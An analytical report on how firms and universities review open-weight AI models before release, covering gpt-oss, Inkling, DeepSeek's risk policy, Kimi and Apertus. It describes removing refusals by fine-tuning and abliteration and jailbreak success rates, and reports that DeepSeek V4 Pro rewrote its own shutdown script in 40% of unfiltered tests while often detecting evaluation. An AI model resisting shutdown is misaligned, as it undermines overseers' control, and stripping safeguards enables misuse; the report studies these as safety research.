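Supporters and sceptics of open-weight AI both have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that chipmakers such as Nvidia gain from every model that creates demand for hardware, while Anthropic, the industry's clearest sceptic, sells access to closed models.

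Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contains good evidence that open weights can help defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's network and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Its staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. They did not know which model the attacker had used. This was a single incident, and closed providers could have met the same need by giving verified security teams a less restricted version, but Hugging Face had no such version available at the time.

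In cases like this, the openness argument answers the worry about irreversibility, because defenders also keep the model permanently. If they can find and close weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, permanent access for both may leave the public safer. Amodei agrees with much of the letter but denies that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The cyber example doesn't settle the question for biology, where defenders may have nothing they can quickly patch.

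Irreversibility is an advantage in the argument about power, because a company that can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw a useful one, raise its price or refuse to serve a whole country. The AI Frontiers commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a handful of firms. It proposes sharing the job of preventing harm with others, such as banks, which can block payments, and suppliers, which can control the ingredients of weapons. This is a good reason not to withhold models whose dangers others can contain. It is a much weaker reason to release a model that could cause a catastrophe despite those safeguards, because the developer couldn't withdraw the model after the safeguards failed.

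Supporters of openness can also argue that closed releases are harder to undo than they look. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says only that developers of closed models can "in theory" cut off malicious users. In a 2024 submission to the US government, Hugging Face noted that a company may be reluctant to delete a model that a popular product depends on. Thieves might also take closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. These points narrow the difference between open and closed models, but even a reluctant company can withdraw a closed model under pressure, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

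Buytaert argues that responsibility should follow control. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site's owner is to blame, not the volunteers who wrote the code. Similarly, a company that builds a product around an open model controls which tools the model can reach and which actions need human approval, so it should answer for those choices. This approach works well for accidents in products, but it does little to stop someone who runs a model at home to do harm and controls all the permissions.

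Buytaert calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model made catastrophic harm much easier, but he expected that one eventually would. For such a model, publication could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control over it. By Buytaert's principle, the developer would then bear most of the responsibility for checking the model, because nobody else could stop its release.

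In practice, Amodei and Buytaert disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Buytaert also says developers have a duty to test. They differ more over what should happen when the tests leave doubt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests why no single default will suit every model: some might enable acute misuse if opened, while others might hinder science or concentrate power if closed.

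### What to expect from each type

If institutions treat weights much as they treat software, their habits lead to different predictions.

| Type | Relevant software habits | Expected review of weights | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Specialist security review, a manager who decides, gradual rollout | Dangerous-capability tests and limited trials, but few public reasons for the decision | Firms often publish capable models with no sign of such tests |
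| Open-source community | Public rules and votes, test versions open to all | Public discussion of quality and licences, but little staged release | Communities hold weights back because of possible misuse |
| University or research institute | The research group decides, often when a paper comes out | Detailed methods, but few formal checks and nobody outside the group who can refuse | An independent body regularly reviews releases and sometimes stops them |

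Firms have the most useful experience. Microsoft's security process already covered how an attacker might misuse a product, and a firm that sells access to models can test one behind its own API before publishing the weights. But firms are also used to monitoring and correcting products after launch, and the managers who approve releases may have commercial reasons to hurry.

Open-source communities will probably leave the best public records. They will probably also publish earliest, because their methods depend on outsiders finding faults and many will lack the money to host a model for a trial period. How careful they are will probably vary widely, as it does between Debian and XZ Utils.

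The prediction is less certain for universities. Their software habits suggest that they do little formal review before release, but a university skipping a bioweapons test would confirm this only if its model were as capable as the ones firms test.

None of the three has a software habit that closely matches the worst-case fine-tuning test. Microsoft's penetration tests come closest, but they are designed to find defects in a product that is supposed to resist attack. If old habits largely determine how institutions review weights, this test should be rare everywhere but most common among firms with experienced security teams.

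## What review do firms apply before publishing weights?

OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and the Chinese company DeepSeek have explained their pre-release checks in enough detail to compare with the checklist. OpenAI and Thinking Machines described tests on particular models, while DeepSeek published rules for future releases. These are the developers' own accounts, and a company that had done very little would have nothing to write up, so they show what checks firms can do but not how often firms do them.

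### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the launch, planned for the following week, so the company could run more safety tests.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the main tests, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran at OpenAI on the larger version. They complain that developers such as Google and Meta had estimated the harm from open-weight models by reporting how often the published version refused unsafe requests. That is a little unfair to Meta, which had also run trials of whether Llama 3 helped people plan attacks. But refusal rates are a poor measure of what an attacker could turn the model into, which is what OpenAI wanted to assess.

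Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who is skilled in machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, retraining private copies of gpt-oss to stop it refusing harmful requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks.

Retraining easily removed almost all of the model's refusals, and its general abilities held up. Trained refusals would therefore not stop a capable attacker, so OpenAI's case for release had to depend on what the model could do once it stopped refusing.

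OpenAI judged this using its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a retrained gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below High too. For biology, Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, open-weight models that people could already download.

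In biology, the retrained copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally scored higher than the three open models, but on most tests at least one of those models matched or came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI also ran four biology tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. On these, the retrained copies did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web browsing.

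Retraining gpt-oss for cyber attacks hardly helped. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the exercises on simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The result was likely to become outdated quickly because developers were working hard to fix those weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace.

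OpenAI researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. They said this finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI compared a worst-case version of gpt-oss with rival open models it hadn't retrained, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Other limitations of the study made it look less dangerous. The training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and a determined attacker might have found something better. Most of the biology tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. OpenAI did not retrain the model for self-improvement, the third danger its framework covers, because it thought gpt-oss was far below the threshold.

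Wallace and colleagues also disclosed that one safeguard seems not to have worked. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's early training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. A company that only wanted to look careful could have reported the cut without the comparison.

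Outsiders had a smaller part in the review. OpenAI ran tests with SecureBio and received comments on the study from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from other researchers. SecureBio's tests leave out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because the tests were finished before those models appeared. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the delay, so OpenAI must have made its own comparison with Kimi K2 afterwards. OpenAI evidently used some of the extra weeks to update its comparison.

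The study doesn't name who made the decision. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach High. Under the Preparedness Framework, this group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leaders decide, so the people who could refuse the release also had the most to gain from it. They were at least willing to move the launch date, but gpt-oss passed its tests fairly comfortably, so the case doesn't show what they would have done if it had failed.

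### Thinking Machines' Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab is an American start-up that several former OpenAI staff helped to found in 2025. In July 2026 it released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which handle text, images and sound. The company explains how it reviewed them in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not think test scores alone could answer this, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or how easily people could obtain and customise it, would make a harmful ability easier to use. This was sensible, because two models can contain the same information about making explosives while one is much easier for an amateur to run.

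The company's own staff tested the two models in three areas. The first was knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of cyberattacks, and the ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second was a wide range of ordinary harmful requests, including some in which the model could use software tools. The third covered text, images and sound in 17 languages and paired each harmful request with a harmless one that looked similar, so a model that refused everything would fail the harmless half. In all three areas, the two models did about as well as other open-weight models.

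Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get it to show dangerous abilities in weapons and cyber attacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. These tests covered a wider range of risks than the outside testing of gpt-oss, which concentrated on biology.

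Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to find out how dangerous Inkling could become in the worst case. After all three kinds of test, the company concluded that releasing the model was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models.

The company had a commercial reason to hope for this result, since it sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models. Still, it completed most of the checklist little more than a year after its founding. Firms' software habits suggested that worst-case fine-tuning tests would be most common at companies with experienced security teams. Inkling suggests that a young company can run such tests too, perhaps because its staff bring the practice from older laboratories.

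Thinking Machines Lab also sets out a plan to widen access to more dangerous models in stages. For example, a developer might start with a monitored API and then allow fine-tuning on its own machines, with special access for people who defend computer systems. At each stage the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that the company holds back can become safe to publish once defences have improved.

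### DeepSeek's rules for future releases

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the four dangers the policy covers: cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will place each new model at one of three levels, L1 to L3, by comparing it with existing models.

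| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models that companies keep on their own servers | Analyse the model against red lines, put safeguards in place, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
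| L3 | Level with or above those leading models | Show and record a safety margin below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. DeepSeek assigns a level to each danger separately, with no overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could be mediocre at most things and still be the best open model for designing a toxin, which an average score would hide.

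DeepSeek offers its models both as downloadable weights and as a service on its own machines. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each form of release now needs its own approval, so DeepSeek may offer a model through its website and still withhold the weights. This improves on a single approval for both, because the same model carries different risks in each form.

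Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it in all four areas without the filters it runs on its own servers, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. This is a weaker check than the worst-case fine-tuning tests that OpenAI and Thinking Machines ran, because a model without filters may still refuse dangerous requests until an attacker retrains it. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will favour safeguards that keep working after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed Chinese news report on the policy.

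The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can also invite outside experts. On paper it has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because DeepSeek can't publish L2 or L3 weights without its approval. But its regular members all work for DeepSeek, and some come from teams that want the release to go ahead. The company partly makes up for this by keeping the staff who test models separate from the staff who manage releases.

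凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) says that DeepSeek will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and may pause it, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

The policy's main weakness is that it relies heavily on judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on experts, sets no numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. Future model cards will list the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. Readers will see that DeepSeek found a safety margin, but perhaps not how large it was or how the company measured it. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether AI companies will follow rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's policy is only days old, so there is no record yet of whether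 the company will follow it in such cases.

### An outside evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, published an assessment of DeepSeek's leading model, V4 Pro. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of the August 2026 version. DeepSeek paid for the work, but Concordia designed and interpreted the tests. The two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or block the findings. These are good terms for a paid evaluation. However, Concordia shares some of DeepSeek's thinking, since it helped write the framework from which DeepSeek's policy takes its red-line categories.

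Concordia AI compared V4 Pro with its April predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In all five areas tested, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models. V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It did better than experts or other human comparison groups on some biology tests, and Concordia thought the model might make certain laboratory problems easier to solve.

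The model's safeguards were a bigger concern, because its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when Concordia deliberately tried to get round them. Filters like those DeepSeek can run on its servers raised the scores by about 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights would not get this benefit.

In 40% of relevant cases tested without the filters, V4 Pro also rewrote a script that would have shut it down, compared with 12% when the filters were on. However, the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, and Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting the result.

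This was a serious evaluation, but it reached the public too late to count as a check before release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, dates the model's release to 13 August and the report to 25 November, by which time anyone could have downloaded the weights. Concordia also tested the model only through an API, so its results don't show how dangerous a retrained copy could become.

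The evaluation also shows a possible gap in DeepSeek's new rules. If Concordia was right that V4 Pro was less capable than the best open model in every dangerous area, it would apparently count as L1 today. DeepSeek could publish it without asking the ethics committee, even though attackers could easily get round its safeguards. The ordinary safety assessment might still catch the problem, but the extra conditions for L2 would not apply.

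### Firms that publish less

DeepSeek was much more secretive in 2025, although it let a scientific journal's referees examine its R1 model. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had evaluated its models for serious risks to the public but had not released the results. They link such secrecy to the Chinese government's caution about the subject. If the report was accurate, an outsider judging DeepSeek by its publications would have underestimated how much it tested.

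Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on one demanding coding test, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Although coding and hacking are different skills, a model this close to the leading closed models deserves particularly careful cyber tests.

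According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot reduced the amount of hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the launch post as mostly benchmark gains, but with an unusually frank section on how Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks.

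It is harder to tell how well removing data worked. OpenAI cut back biology data in gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores, so removing data doesn't guarantee a less dangerous model. Moonshot measured the model's ability directly, which is better evidence, but Maier points out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were available. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model on the missing material, a risk that a worst-case fine-tuning test would examine.

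Moonshot AI offered the model through its apps and API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave customers up to 12 days to discover problems first. This looks like a staged release, but a stage is useful as a safety check only if the developer may decide not to proceed. Moonshot made that harder by announcing both dates together, because withholding the weights would have meant breaking a public promise to customers. It could still have done so if a severe problem had emerged. The weights have since appeared on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

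Tencent, a much larger Chinese firm, had two safety companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). The timing was better than in DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia because Tencent could still have acted on the testers' findings.

We can't assume that a firm runs any particular check before publishing weights. The table compares the five companies on the four checklist items where they differ most.

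| Firm | Power to refuse | Test of what attackers could do with the weights | Outside testing | Stages before the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group | Worst-case fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity | Biology tests with SecureBio, before release | Private testing only |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | The company | Worst-case fine-tuning | Four organisations, before release | Early access for testers |
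| DeepSeek, rules of December 2026 | Ethics committee for L2 and L3 | Tests without server-side filters | Summaries of any outside tests in the model card | DeepSeek must consider them for L2 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | The company | Measured and reduced attack-writing ability | Customers could use the hosted model | Planned hosted access of up to 12 days |
| Tencent, Hy4 | The company | Not known | Two safety firms, before release | Early access for testers |

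No outsider in any of these cases had the power to stop a release, and none of the tests led a firm to withhold weights permanently. The models may simply have been safe enough, but the most important part of the process, withholding weights when tests find a model unsafe, remains untried.

### How small increases can add up

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all compare a new model with existing ones to estimate marginal risk, the additional risk its release would create. This is reasonable because if a dozen models on Hugging Face can already explain how to pick a particular lock, withholding a thirteenth protects nobody and deprives honest users of its other uses. Comparison is also easier than measuring danger directly. Researchers can usually tell which of two models scores higher on a biology test, even if they can't say what score would mean that a model could enable a novice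 to make a weapon.

But marginal risk is a poor rule on its own, because every release changes the baseline it is measured against. Suppose, for illustration, that testers can score how much a model would help someone carry out a biological attack, from 0 to 100. The best open model scores 40, and experts agree that nobody should publish a model that scores 60 or more. Developers treat an increase of up to 3 points over the best open model as immaterial, and each new release scores exactly 3 points higher than the last.

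| Release | Best open model beforehand | New model | Increase the developer reports | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2nd | 43 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| 4th | 49 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 7th | 58 | 61 | 3 | 21 |
| 10th | 67 | 70 | 3 | 30 |

The best open model's score starts at 40 and rises by three points with each release, so it reaches 58 with the sixth release and crosses the line with the seventh, at 61. If a new leader appeared every month, this would take seven months. Each of the ten developers can honestly report no material increase, although together they raise the score from 40 to 70.

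The 3-point step is invented but plausible. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above the DeepSeek model, and Wallace and colleagues warn that the margin of error on some of their tests was several points. A developer could therefore miss a step of this size or dismiss it as noise.

Wallace and colleagues say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk, in case a series of releases gradually pushes open models to High without any one making an obvious jump. OpenAI's review partly did this. It compared gpt-oss with o3 because o3 was below High, and the definition of High doesn't change when someone publishes a better model. In the example, a fixed threshold of 60 would stop the seventh release, however small its increase.

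Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion about Inkling gave less assurance, because the company compared the model's risks with those existing open-weight models already pose. Inkling's results were also "in line with other open-weight models", which is reassuring only if those models are safe. That was probably enough for Inkling, which was some way behind the most capable models. The company's wider plan to open a model only as far as the evidence supports could include a fixed limit on risk, but assessing marginal risk alone would not set one.

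DeepSeek combines fixed red lines with extra review for any model that equals or beats the best open one. This targets the right models, because one that scores below the current leader can't raise the top score. Every release in the table does raise it, so each would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If the best closed model stayed at 55 throughout, the fifth release, with a score of 55, would already be L3. 程 also reports that DeepSeek will record each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, so a reviewer should see the cumulative 21 points as well as the marginal 3.

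An L1 model may still increase the danger if it is cheaper to run or easier to retrain than the leading model, so the other questions Thinking Machines asked about Inkling are useful. The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves up as closed models improve. Only the red lines can provide a fixed limit, and DeepSeek leaves those to expert judgement. A committee that has already approved several small steps may be inclined to place a red line slightly higher than it first did.

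Other companies can also move the boundary between L1 and L2. If a less careful firm publishes a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's next model, scoring 62, would fall below the best open model and count as L1, even though it is above the line that experts agreed on. DeepSeek might reasonably argue that its model gives attackers nothing they don't already have. Its general rule against releasing models with unacceptable risk would still apply, but the case for using it would look weak. Red lines work much better if all the leading firms share them, because otherwise the least careful firm sets the baseline for the rest.

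Even if developers share a limit on what they will release, one of them has to be the first to withhold a model. In the example this is the seventh developer, whose model is only 3 points better than one anybody can download, and whose six competitors have already published theirs. Its managers will feel, with some justification, that they have done nothing worse than the others. They are more likely to accept withholding the model if they publicly committed to the limit before they knew whose model would reach it.

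## What review do universities and research institutes apply before publishing weights?

OpenAI and DeepSeek each set up an internal group to review risky models. Universities already have several bodies that review research, and some can stop a project. But these bodies exist mainly to protect volunteers in experiments, laboratory staff and the public, so they may never learn that a research group is publishing model weights.

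### Who could stop a release?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed new biosafety rules in August 2026. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) names three pillars of oversight at research institutions: ethics boards for studies of people, committees for studies of animals, and biosafety committees. Ethics boards do not consider the long-range effects of new knowledge, and animal committees have no reason to review a language model. Current biosafety rules cover work with altered or synthetic genetic material. NIH would extend them to all biohazards, but a model that could help someone alter a virus is not a biohazard in any ordinary sense of the word.

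Rules on dual-use research, meaning research that others could misuse, look more promising. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced its 2024 policy with the current one, which bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Such research makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and could seriously harm society. An institution whose federally funded work might come close to this must set up a review group of at least five people who know the life sciences and have no stake in the project. The group and the researcher assess the risks together, and an independent national panel then advises the agency that would fund the work. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

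None of the firms' models faced an outside check this strong. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern. It applies once researchers plan to use the computer's output to make or modify an organism, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes its reach over AI in the same way. A university group could therefore train a model to design viruses and publish the weights without seeking approval under this policy, but a group would need federal review to make one of those viruses.

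A cautious university might still apply two of the policy's provisions to model weights. Under the policy, institutions should avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and the possible serious consequences of research include an "information hazard." A dangerous model could arguably fall under both. But neither provision requires anyone to examine weights before they are uploaded, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review groups, so some of these groups may not exist yet.

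Whether these rules apply depends more on federal funding than on the type of institution. A company with a federal life-sciences grant has to comply, while a university or company without one is only encouraged to. The rules probably affect universities more, because so much academic biology depends on federal grants.

Universities also employ export-control specialists, who advise on sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreign colleagues. The July policy does not change the export regulations, which have long excluded technology and software that anybody can freely obtain, as well as the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. These exclusions protect ordinary science, but they also mean that a group may need advice before sharing a private model with one colleague overseas, yet generally doesn't need it to release the same model to everyone on Hugging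 Face.

Researchers at Stanford designed the university's Ethics and Society Review to cover some of what ethics boards leave out. Applicants to certain Stanford grant programmes, initially one for AI, must describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of academics from several fields discusses the statement with them, and they get the money only after completing the process. In a survey after the first year, 58% of the researchers who answered felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. The panel can hold up funding, but it does its review when the model is still a proposal and nobody knows what it will be able to do. Teams with other funding can skip the process.

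In most cases, then, the people who built the model decide whether to publish its weights, and how careful they are depends on the review process they choose to set up.

### Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technology universities, lead the Apertus project with the Swiss supercomputing centre, CSCS. They publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Their first models came out in September 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project reviewed its next two models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion weights and can handle images and sound as well as text.

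Staff manually test every version they might release, and one danger that is both serious and likely is enough to block it. The project's safety and security lead adds a recommendation to the results, and both go to whoever makes the final decision. The testers work in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because many people in Switzerland speak it but models are trained on much less of it.

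Reviewers learn little from a model's refusals if its weights will be public, so the testers also make private copies that no longer refuse. They do this with abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the internal pattern associated with refusing. The project gave these copies to its outside testers too. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by also training its private copies to be better at biology and hacking, whereas abliteration only uncovers knowledge the model already has. Testing abliterated copies is still more demanding than the test DeepSeek has promised, which leaves the model's trained refusals in place.

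| Danger | What testers tried | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass harm | A moderately skilled amateur asks how to make one at home | Without refusals, realistic-looking recipes that were too incomplete to follow and no better than the web |
| Cyber attacks | An outside security firm tried to use the model for attacks | Some help, but well below other common open-weight models |
| Sexual abuse | Requests based on Swiss court cases | Better refusals than Apertus 1.0; without refusals, no more help than similar models |
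| Influence campaigns | Fake biographies, posts and articles in less common languages | Free online detectors could still recognise the text |
| Harmful health advice | Questions that assume a dangerous claim is true | Warnings in every language except Serbian |

Some of these tests are stronger than others. The influence-campaign result is not very reassuring, since hardly anyone runs a social media post through a detector before believing it. In the weapons test, Xu and colleagues left out biological and nuclear weapons because an amateur at home would lack the equipment or materials. They consider such tests important for the most capable models but not a main concern for one of this size. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to save effort, but it relies on a judgement about what the model can do, which the tests are meant to establish.

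Three outside organisations had early access. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss civil protection office, looked at weapons, the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus looked at the overall risk, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense looked at hacking. The technical report gives Orange Cyberdefense's main conclusion but not Spiez Laboratory's. The detailed criteria are also private because they could help someone with bad intentions. Readers can ask for the report of the manual tests.

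A month before release, another 15 organisations were given private access to the weights to check that they would run properly. One of them traced a fault that let the larger model invent the results of software tools it had called, and the project corrected it. This counts as a review stage because the project had time to act on what the testers found.

Users must also accept a use policy on Hugging Face to get the public download, and the project can then tell them about repaired versions. But the Apache 2.0 licence lets them pass copies on to people who have not accepted the policy.

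Xu and colleagues say they thought releasing Apertus was safe mainly because the models are not very capable. The smaller model complied with only 1.3% of harmful requests that testers made directly, but with 31.5% of those that used tricks people had written to get round refusals.

Refusals matter even less because the project also publishes versions of the model from several points in its training, including from before it learned to refuse much. On a set of borderline requests, most of them harmless, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages. Somebody who dislikes those refusals can download the earlier version. This is consistent with the project's reasoning, but it means the case for release weakens every time Apertus improves.

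The reviewers found several weaknesses that might have blocked a release and judged each acceptable. They accepted the bad health advice in Serbian partly because other common open-weight models did worse. This is marginal-risk reasoning again, and its drawback is that the least careful developer sets the standard. They also released the models without finishing a planned test of how people relate to them, because they ran out of time. The omission was probably minor, and plenty of developers would have left it out of the report, but it suggests that the schedule influenced the decision to release.

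Apertus has more formal checks than some of the firms, although universities' software habits suggested that a research group would decide on its own with few. The project still appears to make the final decision itself, as every firm did. Apertus is also a very unusual academic project. More than 100 people worked on version 1.5, with an allocation of 9 million hours of processor time, and a government civil-protection laboratory was willing to test it, which is more help than a doctoral student with a new model can expect.

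### OLMo and LLaDA

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the data and code for its OLMo language models along with the weights. In 2023 it introduced the ImpACT licences, which classed data and models as low, medium or high risk, with stricter conditions at each level. Ai2 also asked people who built on a release to report the likely effects of what they made. It put Dolma, the text collection it used to train OLMo, under the medium-risk licence, then moved it to a standard open-data licence in 2024. It released the OLMo weights under Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use.

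Before choosing one of these licences, someone at Ai2 had to decide how risky the release was. That step takes little effort and is worth keeping even if an institute drops the licences. It might reasonably do so, since companies' lawyers dislike unfamiliar terms and a breach of contract won't deter somebody planning an attack.

Xu and colleagues included OLMo 3 in their own safety tests, which allows a rough comparison. One test consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where guessing would score about 25%. The other measures how often harmful requests succeed.

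| Model | Developer | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Universities | 53.5% | 26.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Research institute | 49.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Firm (Alibaba) | 45.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Firm (Meta) | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The two firms' models have the highest and lowest values in both columns, with those from the universities and the institute in between. Meta's model is much larger and older than Alibaba's, so the difference doesn't show which company was more careful, and any of the four models could have passed a thorough review. But academic models of this size evidently contain no less knowledge of dangerous subjects than a company's, so a university has as much reason as a firm to test a small language model before releasing it.

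LLaDA, from Renmin University of China and the company Ant Group, looks more like an ordinary academic release. It starts with a blank answer and fills in the gaps over several rounds, whereas most language models write one piece at a time from left to right. The 2025 paper that introduced it is about whether this method can compete with the usual one, and it reports tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and Chinese. The group also published the model's 8 billion weights under a permissive licence.

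The group may have considered misuse without writing about it, and it had less reason to worry than OpenAI did. LLaDA performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which people could already download, so an expensive trial of whether LLaDA helped with bioweapons would have been hard to justify. A short test of the kind in the table would have been affordable. It might even have been scientifically interesting, because refusals could work differently in a model that generates text in a different order.

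### Peer review

Academic work normally faces one independent check, peer review before journal publication. The best-known case for a large language model involves a company, DeepSeek, which released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model that September.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. After the referees commented, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and explained more about its training data and safety. The published paper has a substantial safety section. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), DeepSeek used both standard tests and its own, and found open models particularly vulnerable to attacks. The paper acknowledges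 that people can trick R1 into giving dangerous answers and that further training can weaken its protections, and it rates the model's safety as moderate without external filters.

The review therefore left the public better informed. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks unless developers share much of this process publicly. But in the essay *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a critic of the paper complains that its main text covers the training data in a single sentence.

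None of this could affect the release, since people had already downloaded R1 from Hugging Face more than 10.9 million times by the time the paper appeared.

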